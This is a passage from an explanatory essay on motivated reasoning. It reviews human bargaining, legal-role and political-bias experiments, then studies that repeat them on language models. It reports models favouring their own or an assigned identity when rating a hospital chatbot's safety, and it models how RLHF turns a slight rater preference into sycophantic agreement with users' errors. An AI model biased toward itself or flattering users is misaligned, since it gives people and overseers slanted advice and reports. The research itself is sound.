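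Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers had told everyone their side at the start, and had found that pairs with wider gaps settled less often. In his lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) says this result had another possible explanation and leaves his students to find it. Presumably he meant something like stubbornness, since a stubborn person might both guess high and bargain hard. In the 1995 experiment, stubborn people were as likely to be in one group as in the other. Both groups read the same file and bargained for the same money, and they differed only in whether they knew, while reading and judging, which answer would suit them.

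Once the late group learned their sides, they had as much to gain from a favourable judge as everyone else. Yet most of them settled, as if their first, neutral reading still held. The researchers had expected this because they thought it was easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. Similarly, Tetlock's warning that people would have to justify their judgments helped only if it came before the evidence.

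The students' ratings of the arguments support the same conclusion. After bargaining, they rated how much weight a judge would give to sixteen arguments, eight for each side, and tended to think the arguments for their own side would count for more. In an earlier version of the experiment, described by Stark and Milyavsky, people also remembered more of the arguments that favoured them. Kunda's account of biased search would predict this.

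The effect appeared with very little money at stake. At the experiment's exchange rate, the $18,555 gap was worth less than two dollars. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results.

People with much more at stake seem to behave similarly. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) discusses a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked both sides which other districts were comparable to their own, and the unions tended to name districts that paid better. But this was a survey, and Autor observes that either side may have answered strategically.

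### A side without a stake

In the motorcycle case, people who were given a side had both money to win and a role to play. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports the effect of the role alone. In Spamann's corporate law classes, 391 students took part in mock Supreme Court arguments about a real insider-trading case, *U.S. v. Newman*. They worked in groups of three, with one student randomly assigned to argue for the government, one to argue for Newman and one to sit as a justice. Afterwards they predicted in an anonymous survey which side would win.

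More than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for Newman. The justices were in between. Most of the students had learned their role no more than about forty minutes earlier, and none of them stood to gain anything if the government won. In two of the semesters, half the students first read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as a "neutral, sober observer", but it made no detectable difference.

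Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" for this. He cites *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014), which observed that the bias continues after people give up the role, and with it any motive to favour one side. He thinks a better explanation may be that people who start to lean one way reinterpret the rest of the evidence until it all fits together.

That may be right, but a bias can outlast the motive that caused it. A student who wanted to win while she was reading would still have a one-sided memory of the case an hour later. Being assigned a side may also be enough to make people care who wins. Engel and Glockner describe an experiment in which people investigated a university cheating case for either the university or the student and were told to be fair and objective. The assignment still biased their judgment, and it also affected what they wished for.

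So the bias needs a side, and perhaps a wish, but it doesn't need a personal stake.

Several attempts to remove the bias have failed. Telling people about it did not reduce it in the motorcycle case, because they expected their opponents to be biased but thought themselves immune. Stark and Milyavsky report that Engel and Glockner offered students 100 euros for correctly predicting a court's ruling in a simulated criminal case, but those who had played prosecutor or defence counsel remained as biased as before.

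A simpler method, asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case, worked much better. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) ran the motorcycle case again with 49 pairs of business students, all of whom knew their sides from the start. Some of the pairs were asked to make the list before making their guesses. The gap between the two sides' guesses was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it, and the share of pairs who settled rose from 65% to 96%. The list made students look at evidence they would otherwise have passed over, without giving them a new reason to want the truth.

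When Stark and Milyavsky tried the method on 468 law students, it reduced the bias in their predictions of what a judge would do but not in their views of what was fair. They also cite a study in which a similar exercise did not help practising lawyers. That study's researchers suggested that lawyers with real cases resist correction more because they have more invested in the outcome. If so, a personal stake may do more to maintain a bias than to create it.

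Stark and Milyavsky also measured how strongly each student preferred having any definite answer to being left in doubt. Students with a strong preference were more biased toward their assigned side. Any answer that ends the uncertainty satisfies this preference, so it is neither a directional goal nor an accuracy goal. A reasoner that settles too quickly might therefore end up one-sided without caring which side it is on.

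### Arithmetic about guns

Most people care more about politics than about a stranger's motorcycle accident, and they often have friends who would think less of them for changing their minds. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested whether politics can interfere even with arithmetic. They first gave 1,111 American adults a short test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers. They then showed some of them the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

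| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

About 75% of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with about 84% of those who didn't use it, so the cream users did worse. Seeing this requires comparing the rates, because the largest number in the table, 223, makes the cream seem to work at a glance. More than half of the people in the experiment got the problem wrong, though the more numerate people did better.

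Other people saw the same numbers with different labels. The rows showed cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns showed whether crime had gone down or up. The researchers could make the correct answer favour either side of the gun debate by swapping the column headings.

In the gun version, people were more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. Among people who were good with numbers, those whose side the data supported were about 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those whose side it contradicted. Among less numerate people, the difference was about 25 points. Kahan and his co-authors concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, doing the division only when they didn't like the quick answer.

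The evidence that ability can make motivated reasoning worse has weakened. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with a plan registered in advance, in *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy*, and did not find that numerate people were more biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reached the same conclusion with a large sample chosen to represent Americans, in *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*. The simpler finding, that people do worse when the correct answer is politically unwelcome, has held up better than the claim that skill increases the effect.

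### When prior beliefs look like wishes

Even that simpler finding may have nothing to do with wishes, because wishes and prior beliefs have long been hard to tell apart. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, point out that random assignment does not solve this problem. An experimenter can randomly decide which result a person sees, but not what the person already believes, so an unwelcome result is usually also a surprising one.

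A reasonable person should be more suspicious of surprising results. Suppose half of all studies on handgun bans are sound and get the right result, while the other half are no better than a coin toss. One reader thinks there is an 80% chance that bans reduce crime, and another thinks the chance is 20%. Both see a study with the result that bans reduce crime, and each asks how likely the study is to be sound.

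The first reader expects a sound study to give this result 80% of the time and a bad one to give it 50% of the time. For her, the chance that the study is sound is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. The second reader expects a sound study to give this result only 20% of the time, so for him the chance is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. They disagree sharply about the study's quality, even though both followed the rules of probability and neither wanted a particular result.

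This problem remains even though Kahan asked what the numbers in the table showed, not whether bans work. A person's views about guns are strictly irrelevant to that question, but checking takes effort, and people sensibly check surprising results more carefully. A cook who reads that a cake needs two cups of salt will look at the recipe again, though she has no stake in the matter.

Prior beliefs can also do damage when people have no wish for them to be true. Autor describes an experiment in which Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) had volunteers play detectives questioning suspects, some of whom had staged a theft of $100. The researchers told some detectives that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that only 20% were. The detectives who expected guilt were more likely to find it, which was partly reasonable given what they had been told. But other people listened to recordings of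 the interviews, and they judged 40% of the suspects guilty when the detective had expected guilt and 30% when the detective had expected innocence. The difference fell a little short of the usual standard for statistical significance. If the difference is real, the detectives' expectations changed how the suspects came across, and so changed the evidence.

To show that wishes also matter, an experimenter needs welcome and unwelcome messages that are equally surprising. In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), the economist Michael Thaler created such messages by first asking people factual questions on subjects such as crime, immigration and income mobility. For each question, they gave the figure they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message that the true answer was above or below that figure. The message came from either a source that always told the truth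 or one that always lied, and they had to say how likely it was to have come from the truthful one.

Suppose a Republican guesses the crime rate under a Democratic president, and he thinks the true rate is equally likely to be higher or lower than his guess. A truthful source and a lying source are then equally likely to say "higher", and equally likely to say "lower", so he can't tell from either message which source sent it. His guess already reflects his prior beliefs about crime, so those beliefs give him no reason to trust one message more than the other.

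On political questions, people rated messages that favoured their party as more likely to be true than messages that favoured the other party, by about nine percentage points on average, even though Thaler paid them for accurate ratings. The method isn't perfect, because people may not know exactly where the midpoint of their own beliefs lies. Thaler also asked neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, to check for such errors. The result is good evidence that politically motivated reasoning exists, though the effect is considerably smaller than the gaps in studies that don't separate wishes from prior beliefs.

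### Paying people to be right

In surveys, Democrats and Republicans often disagree about matters of record. For example, Republicans are more likely to say that the deficit grew under President Clinton, and Democrats that inflation grew under President Reagan. If wishful thinking causes these errors, giving people a stake in being right should reduce them.

In one experiment in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found that a small payment for each correct answer reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 60%. When they also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. In *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Prior, Sood and Khanna asked Americans about economic conditions such as unemployment and found that paying for accuracy cut partisan bias roughly in half.

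A few cents or a dollar is unlikely to have taught anyone the history of the deficit. More likely, many people already knew or suspected the answer, or knew that they had no idea, but used the question to cheer for their party when they weren't paid. Their stake, like an advocate's, was in what they said, and the payment outweighed it. In Williams's terms, the payment seems to have improved their sincerity more than their accuracy. The effect of paying for "don't know" fits this explanation particularly well, because it suggests that some confident partisan answers did not reflect any belief.

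Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) used a harder task in *Accuracy and Social Motivations Shape Judgements of (Mis)information*. In four experiments, 3,364 Americans judged whether political news headlines were true. Offering them up to a dollar for correct judgments made them more accurate and reduced their partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because they rated true headlines that favoured the other party as more accurate. Many of the headlines were presumably new to them, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking more carefully, though the experiments cannot fully separate this from people reporting their beliefs more honestly.

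The same researchers also asked some participants to pick out the headlines that members of their own party would like. Thinking about what this audience wanted to hear made participants less accurate at telling true headlines from false ones.

These results differ from those of Engel and Glockner's students, whom a much larger reward of 100 euros failed to help, because the two groups were in different situations. Many of the partisans had a better answer available and only needed a reason to give it. The students had formed a one-sided view of the case while working on it, and had no neutral view to fall back on when they made their predictions. A reward for honesty could not help them because they already believed what they were saying.

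### A month's income for a right answer

The payments in most of these experiments may have been too small. Economists have long suspected that people make mistakes in the laboratory because little depends on their answers. Landeo's review describes the evidence on payment size as inconclusive. Part of the problem is that very large rewards are expensive.

In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) could afford large rewards because they worked with 1,236 college students in Nairobi, where their research budget went further. They offered some students nothing for a correct answer, others a normal laboratory payment, and others more than a month's income. The tasks tested four well-known errors, none of which involves what a person wants to be true.

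One of these errors is base-rate neglect, ignoring how common something is. In the textbook example, 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness to an accident, who identifies the colour correctly 80% of the time, says that the taxi was blue. In 100 accidents involving the city's taxis, the witness would correctly call 12 blue taxis blue and mistakenly call 17 green ones blue. The probability that the taxi was blue is therefore 12 out of 29, or about 41%, but many people put it at about 80%.

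The researchers also tested anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it, and trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In the fourth task, people had to work out which possible facts could prove a rule false.

The largest reward, a month's income, made the students try harder, and they took about 40% longer to answer. But their answers improved only slightly, and on some tasks not at all. The reward did not come close to eliminating any of the four errors.

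Someone who doesn't know how to combine a witness's reliability with the number of blue taxis will not discover the method by thinking about the problem for longer. Kunda's account would predict this. The students had only minutes, though, and outside the laboratory a person with a serious stake could look up the method or ask a friend who knows statistics. In that case the stake helps by motivating people to look for a better method, and it may not help at all if they have nowhere to look.

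### Which errors need a stake

A partisan who says the deficit rose when she suspects it fell is the clearest case of an error that depends on a stake. She gets a little satisfaction or her friends' approval from that answer, and a small payment is often enough to change it. A reasoner that gained nothing from its answers would not have this reason to misreport its beliefs.

The one-sided reading of a legal file is harder to classify. Participants in the motorcycle case had money at stake, but Spamann's students showed much the same bias without any. Thaler's experiment indicates that wishes can distort judgment even when prior beliefs cannot explain the result, but simply being put on a team may be enough to create a wish. Removing personal stakes would therefore weaken this bias but not necessarily eliminate it. Someone who has to judge fairly would do better to read the evidence before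 learning which side she is on, or to write down the weaknesses in her own case.

People neglect base rates and anchor on irrelevant numbers even when they don't care about the answer, and almost no reward eliminates these errors. A disinterested judge is just as likely to get the taxicab problem wrong as the driver's lawyer is, unless someone has taught her the method for solving it. The same is true of some errors caused by prior beliefs, as when a detective's expectations shape the interview he is about to evaluate.

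A stake in being right makes people more honest about what they already know and makes them work longer, but the extra work does not reliably lead to better answers. This weakens the worry that a language model without such a stake must reason badly, since much of the stake's effect on people is to increase effort, and training might do the same for a model. People with nothing to lose also misjudge the taxi problem, which weakens the hope that a model will reason well merely because it has nothing to lose. Researchers can test whether models make the same errors by giving them the same problems.

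## Human bias experiments repeated on language models

Most experiments on motivated reasoning consist of a text and some questions, so researchers can give them to a language model almost unchanged. But psychologists wrote them for people who already had motives. Telling a woman that she will have to explain why she supports her party can change how she reads a policy, because she has a party and probably friends in it, whereas a model given the same warning belongs to no group.

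### Four political studies

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four studies of American political opinion with ten models. The original studies, published between 2013 and 2016, had a total of 8,558 participants. Pate and colleagues kept every experimental condition but collected fewer responses for each, with 3,574 responses per model in a full run. They gave the models the same text that people had read, assigned no persona, and asked for numerical answers.

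In one of the studies, people read a summary of a 2007 energy law and rated their support for it from 1 to 7. Some also learned which party backed it. To create a directional goal, the experimenters told some readers that they would later have to justify their party affiliation. To create an accuracy goal, they told others that they would have to justify their opinion of the law. People who expected to defend their party moved toward its position, while the accuracy instruction did not change opinions.

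Another study showed people claims that politicized the science of fracking and carbon nanotubes. These claims lowered support for the technologies, and a warning or a correction raised it again. A study of oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a proposal to give some young immigrants legal status, varied how strong the arguments were and how divided the parties seemed. People sided with their party, and rated its arguments as stronger, only when they read that the parties were polarized. The remaining study, on a tax cut and an education bill, came closest to giving people a personal stake, because it also varied whether the proposal would affect the reader directly.

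Pate and colleagues took the average support in each condition and asked whether the conditions that raised support most among people also raised it most in a model. Their measure, Kendall's tau, compares two rankings. It takes every possible pair of conditions and checks whether people and the model put that pair in the same order. Leaving ties aside,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

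Four conditions make six pairs. If a model orders five of them the same way people do and one the opposite way, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated rankings.

No model showed a strong positive match. The best result was GPT-4o mini's 0.529 on the energy law, meaning it put roughly three in four pairs in the same order as humans did. The same model scored −0.258 on drilling and the DREAM Act. Only three of the 22 comparisons with enough data were both positive and statistically significant.

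Pate and colleagues infer that models without a persona may not imitate human motivated reasoning. That may well be right, but much of the evidence is missing. Ten models and four studies should have given 40 comparisons, but the researchers excluded 18 because more than a tenth of the model's answers were missing in at least one condition. They excluded Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, from all four studies. Some models replied that an AI has no opinions on such matters.

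The number of missing answers also varied with the experimental instructions. On the energy law, Claude 3 Haiku had many missing answers only when the prompt contained the directional instruction, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had them mostly when the prompt contained no instruction about motives. The instructions therefore affected whether these models answered, which a ranking of their answers cannot show.

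All ten models were among their makers' smaller, cheaper ones, and several date from 2024 or earlier. On fracking and nanotubes, nearly every model supported the technology in every condition, so there was little difference between conditions to rank. Chance alone would put some conditions in a different order in a second sample of people, so the models could not be expected to match the first sample perfectly.

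A more basic limit is that the models had no party to defend. Where the original studies split results by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats, because most models' answers lean left. But a model that leans left still doesn't belong to a party, so it has no affiliation to justify when instructed to do so. It also has no income for a tax cut to affect. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that the instructions alone don't produce the human pattern, but they don't show what a model would do if it had a side.

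### Unlike people, but not more accurate

A model that lacks a human bias might judge better than people do, or it might judge badly in another way. The study of drilling and the DREAM Act partly tests this, because its designers had classified each argument as strong or weak, and a reader without a directional goal should rate the strong ones higher. o3-mini and Mistral Small 4 tended to do so on drilling, but only Gemini 2.0 Flash did on the DREAM Act. In the study of taxes and education, only the text around the arguments changed, yet most models' ratings of the arguments varied a good deal between conditions.

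Pate and colleagues also checked whether a model's opinions followed its own ratings of the arguments. If it rated the case for drilling as stronger in one condition than in another, its support for drilling should have been higher in that condition too. They measured this with tau again. For people, tau was 0.788 in one study and 0.904 in the other, and every model scored below the people in the same study. The highest model score was 0.765, for Mistral Small 4 on drilling and the DREAM Act, and the lowest was 0.192, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on taxes and education.

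The human figures could reflect either good reasoning or motivated reasoning. Someone who has already decided to support drilling will tend to find the arguments for it stronger, so her ratings will agree with her opinion. A low figure for a model may mean only that it answered each question without regard to the others. When Pate and colleagues asked some of the models to give their reasons before the numbers, GPT-4o mini's figures rose from 0.526 to 0.79 and from 0.388 to 0.652, but the models' opinions matched people's no better than before.

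### Giving the model a side

A prompt can give a model the political party that these models lacked. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025), Dash and colleagues told models to adopt identities that included a political affiliation. Models with a political persona tended to interpret evidence in ways that suited that persona. Pate and colleagues also cite work by Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, who found that giving models an occupation and a goal changed how the models summarized legal material.

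People behave similarly when an experimenter assigns them a side. Spamann's law students, for example, leaned toward the side they had argued. But if a user asks a model to answer as a loyal Republican would, and loyal Republicans misread a table about gun control, then a misreading is the accurate answer. The bias becomes a fault when the user needed the table read correctly and either wanted the persona to affect only the tone or forgot that it was there.

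Pate and colleagues also tried personas but got a different result. They repeated the study of fracking and nanotubes after giving some models a gender, race, age, education, income, party and ideology, in proportions that matched the original participants. The personas changed the models' answers, but their answers still matched people's only weakly, with every tau below 0.24 and none statistically significant. They take this to suggest that motivational cues do not affect models, even those with personas.

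The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Dash and colleagues tested whether a model's judgment tilted toward its assigned identity, while Pate and colleagues tested whether the model's averages for twelve versions of a text followed the same order as the human averages. A model could reliably favor whichever party a prompt assigned it and still fail Pate and colleagues' test, especially since the averages mixed Democratic and Republican personas, whose opposite biases would partly cancel out.

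### Essays about Putin

Researchers can assign a model a side by giving it a persona. They can also have it write in favour of a side and test whether its later judgments shift toward that side. This second method comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions or beliefs conflict, according to a theory the psychologist Leon Festinger set out in 1957.

*When numbers fail*, a paper on research methods, describes Festinger's best-known experiment, which he ran with James Carlsmith. People spent a long time on dull tasks and then, for either $1 or $20, had to convince another student that the tasks were pleasant. Those paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough to say something false, while those paid $1 lacked that excuse and eased their discomfort by deciding that the tasks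 hadn't been so bad.

Later experimenters often asked people to write an essay against their own view. They told some writers that the choice was theirs and instructed the others to write it. The theory predicts that opinions will shift more among writers who think they chose, since the others can attribute their essays to the instruction.

That prediction did poorly when many laboratories tested it together. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, an experiment led by Vaidis and Sleegers (2024), some students wrote in favour of raising tuition fees. Students who wrote against their own view changed their attitudes more than students who wrote on a neutral subject. But a sense of choice made no significant difference, and Vaidis told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive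 Dissonance*, "We did not replicate the effect of choice on attitude change." Critics say the laboratory setting, or changes since the original studies, might explain the failure.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested the design on GPT-4o, starting in October 2024. In their first study, they collected 150 conversations through the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o wrote an essay in favour of Vladimir Putin in 50 of them, one against him in another 50, and one about the normal distribution, a statistics topic, in the other 50. The researchers then announced an unrelated task and asked for the model's "true perceptions" of Putin, based on its broad knowledge and not on the essay it had just written. The model rated him on four seven-point scales, including one for how good a leader he was.

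Lehr and colleagues found that an essay for Putin raised his ratings by a Cohen's d of 2.16 compared with the conversations about statistics, and an essay against him lowered them by 1.80. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large.

The second study had 900 conversations and added a choice. In half of them, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could "freely choose" which kind of essay to write, but that they already had plenty of one kind and needed the other. In the rest, they told it which kind to write. The choice was only nominal, because the researchers discarded the rare conversations in which the model would not do what they wanted.

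| Comparison of Putin's ratings | Effect size (d), essay ordered | Effect size (d), essay nominally chosen |
|---|---|---|
| After an essay for him, against control | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| After an essay against him, against control | 1.37 | 1.83 |
| After an essay for him, against an essay against him | 3.23 | 4.18 |

It is somewhat misleading to call these effects enormous by the standards of research on people, as Lehr and colleagues do, because d divides an effect by the spread of the answers. Nine hundred people differ in temperament, knowledge and politics, so their answers vary widely. Nine hundred conversations with one model are more like asking the same person repeatedly, which probably narrows the spread and makes d larger. The raw figures are easier to judge. *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports that after nominally choosing an essay, GPT-4o rated Putin's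 leadership 1.5 points higher if the essay was favourable than if it was hostile, and his effect on Russia two points higher. Those are large changes on a seven-point scale for about 600 words to produce. The researchers found the same pattern with essays about Xi Jinping and Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

On the standardized scale that the researchers used for all four questions, the gap between favourable and hostile essays was 1.76 when they ordered the essay and 2.32 when they offered a choice. Choice therefore widened the gap by about a third, but most of the shift appeared without it.

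Lehr and colleagues base their argument on that extra third. They grant that a favourable essay might lead to favourable ratings because a model's output tends to continue the tone of the text before it, but they argue that this tendency should be the same whether the model wrote under orders or by choice. To check whether GPT-4o had written more persuasive essays when it seemed to have a choice, they had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays for quality and positivity. The choice effect was no smaller after they allowed for these ratings. They conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human self, though they say they don't mean consciousness or free will.

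### Whether it matters who wrote the essay

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) objected that the effect doesn't involve a self. Dissonance requires a person to recognize the essay as her own doing. But a language model receives a conversation as one stretch of text that includes both its own words and the user's, and all of it influences what the model writes next.

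To show this, they repeated Lehr's first study three times, varying whether GPT-4o wrote the essay, as before, or the user pasted in a finished one. They ran the comparison once on the ChatGPT website, once through the API that programmers use, and once with the whole exchange presented as a single block of text, labeled to show who had written what. In every version, the ratings of Putin moved in the direction of the essay, whoever had written it.

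This result is a good reason not to interpret Lehr's first study as evidence of dissonance. A person who reads someone else's essay may find it persuasive, but she has no conflict with her own behavior to resolve. But the result does not challenge the choice effect, because Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, and Lehr and colleagues had already conceded that tone might explain its result.

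Cummins and colleagues argue against the choice effect but don't test it with an experiment. They point out that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can alter a model's output dramatically, and that Lehr's data don't show whether the model responded to having a choice or to the wording of the prompt. An order and a polite request with a reason attached differ in many ways besides the freedom they offer. Running the study with twenty different orders and twenty different offers of choice would show whether the effect came from the freedom or the wording.

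*Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), by Lehr and his co-authors, rejects the charge that they had treated the model as human, since they had written only of behaviour that mimics dissonance. It also presents new data that in their view invalidate the objection. Crossing the two designs would produce the data most useful to their case. If nominal choice amplifies the effect of an essay that GPT-4o wrote but not of one that a user pasted in, then authorship matters and tone alone cannot explain the result.

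Even that result would have a simple explanation. Someone who volunteers to write in praise of Putin probably likes him better than someone whose boss ordered the praise. This is true of the people whose writing models learn from, so a model trained to predict text should express warmer opinions after a voluntary tribute than after a compulsory one, even if it feels no discomfort. In 1967, the psychologist Daryl Bem suggested that people similarly infer their own attitudes from what they have done, much as an onlooker would, a theory that Lehr and colleagues discuss.

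If Bem is right, even people don't need a stake in being consistent to show the effect. The large replication found no effect of choice in people, so GPT-4o may have followed the textbook account of human behaviour more closely than humans do.

### Telling a model that it is a rival

People generally think well of themselves and of whatever is connected with them. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) looked for the same bias in eight models, using 72 experiments and about 41,000 queries. In the main test, the model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of words such as "love", "peace", "war" and "terrible", and had to write one of the names next to each word.

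On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all tended to pair good words with their own names and bad words with the rival's. Between 87% and 98% of answers favoured the model being tested, depending on the pairing. When the researchers used GPT-4o through its API, the preference disappeared: 51% of answers favoured its own name over Claude and 53% over Gemini, which is close to chance.

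A chatbot website normally starts each conversation with a hidden instruction that tells the model what it is. GPT-4o received no such instruction through the API, so it had no settled answer about its identity. When the researchers asked it "Which version of Claude are you?", it readily replied that it was Claude 2.0.

This let the researchers control which model GPT-4o identified as. It favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of its answers when they added a line identifying it as ChatGPT, but in only 0.2% when the line identified it as Gemini. The false identity had a smaller effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which favoured its own name over GPT 99% of the time under its true identity and 56% of the time, close to chance, when told that it was ChatGPT. Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models showed a similar bias toward their own names, and it shrank or reversed when they were given a false identity.

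The bias spread to things associated with the name. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave the good words to OpenAI over Google in 98% of its answers, compared with 10% when told it was a rival model. The researchers also invented a model called Kingo and its maker, Ramp AI. Models told they were Kingo favoured both.

Word games don't always predict decisions, so Lehr and colleagues also asked for advice that seemed to matter. In one case, the model used a seven-point scale to rate the safety of a medical chatbot that a hospital was considering. When GPT-4o was assigned the identity of ChatGPT, it gave the chatbot 4.77 if it ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When it was assigned the identity of Gemini, it gave the GPT version 4.57 and the Gemini version 5.12. The differences were smaller when the models rated an applicant for a marketing job who had praised one AI model and dismissed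 another. Across the job applicants, the hospital chatbot and a piece of security software, the ratings favoured the assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests. All four exceptions came from Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one of them, it was correctly identified as Gemini but rated a chatbot that ran on Claude as safer than one that ran on Gemini.

Lehr and colleagues considered two other explanations for the models' bias towards an assigned identity: that models favour any name they are given, and that they were playing a part. The line "You are not ChatGPT" did not have the same effect as assigning an identity, and often made the models favour the other name, which suggests that mentioning a name is not enough to produce the bias. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased hardly changed the bias either. In the practical decisions, the share of answers that favoured the assigned identity went from 65.6%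 to 64.9%. Lehr and colleagues take this as evidence against mere role-play, since a model that was only obeying instructions should have obeyed this one too.

That inference is weaker than the finding. Spamann's reminder to be neutral had no effect on his law students' bias either, and their bias had begun with a role. A bias can survive an instruction to be neutral because the instruction doesn't show where the bias comes in. The researchers have better evidence from another experiment, which used no names and assigned no identity. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash still paired good words with "me" and "myself" and bad words with "them".

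### A stake, or only a name

If GPT-4o had a stake here, it would most likely be in its own success, or perhaps OpenAI's. That would give it no reason to rate a hospital chatbot as safer because it ran on Gemini, but it did so as soon as one line of text gave GPT-4o the name Gemini. Kingo is an even clearer example, because a model that doesn't exist has no interests to protect.

The training text is enough to explain these results. People tend to write favourably about themselves, their employers and their own side. A model trained to predict such writing will learn to associate good words with "me", and the prompt then determines whom "me" refers to. Experiments of this kind can't rule out that the name also creates an interest, as joining a team does for a person. In that case, the character that the prompt sets up would have something to lose, rather than the network that produces it.

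The essays about Putin move the model's ratings even without an identity, since a pasted essay moves them too. Only the extra effect of choice might depend on the model treating the essay as its own, and that could still be an inference from the text.

Being assigned a side biases people too, but the remedies differ. Spamann's students can't forget which side they argued, whereas a user can start a new conversation without the essay. Similarly, when GPT-4o received no name, its preference between the names disappeared. Leaving out this information gives a model the same advantage as the students in the motorcycle case who learned their side late. However, the user has to know what to leave out, and on a commercial chatbot, the company has usually written the instruction that gives the model its name.

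## Training on human approval and the distortion it produces

Starting a new conversation frees a user from a one-sided essay but not from the habits a model acquired in training. If those habits include pleasing people, the user's stake in an answer could distort it even when the model has no stake. Researchers usually blame training on human approval for such habits.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

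Suppose a user believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One answer agrees with her, and another politely corrects her. Developers show raters many pairs like this, and 60% of the time the raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user.

To turn such comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

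chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible. To predict a 60–40 split, the model has to score the agreement higher by the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40) ≈ 0.405.

The developers then adjust the language model to earn higher scores. Because pushing too hard on the score makes a model worse, they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

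objective = average reward − penalty weight × drift

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's, and then averages this over the new model's answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to this problem. At the optimum, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

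old probability × e^(reward / penalty weight)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, training therefore multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58. A model that started with an even chance of agreeing would end up agreeing about 98% of the time. Other weights and starting points give different results:

| Penalty weight | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
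|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 46% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 87% | 37% |

At a weight of 1, a model that starts out agreeing with the mistake half the time ends up agreeing exactly as often as the raters preferred agreement. At lower weights, it exaggerates their preference. A model that never agreed with the mistake would still never agree with it after training, because the formula only reweights answers the model already gives.

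These figures assume that raters split 60–40 over every such pair, that the reward model reproduces the split exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. Real developers have limited comparisons and computing power, so they only approximate these conditions, and the 98% is not a forecast for any actual chatbot.

If 60% of raters instead preferred the correction, the same training would cut the chance of agreeing from 50% to under 2%.

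How hard developers optimize can even determine whether training makes agreement more or less common. Suppose one in five agreeing answers is so clumsy that raters prefer a correction 99 to 1, but they prefer the other four to a correction 60 to 40. On average, agreeing answers now score lower than corrections, and gentle training with a weight of 3 makes agreement slightly rarer. But hard training with a weight of 0.1 nearly eliminates the clumsy answer and makes the other four much more common, so the model again ends up agreeing about 98% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove in general that a few high-scoring answers can determine the outcome when developers optimize hard.

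### What raters reward

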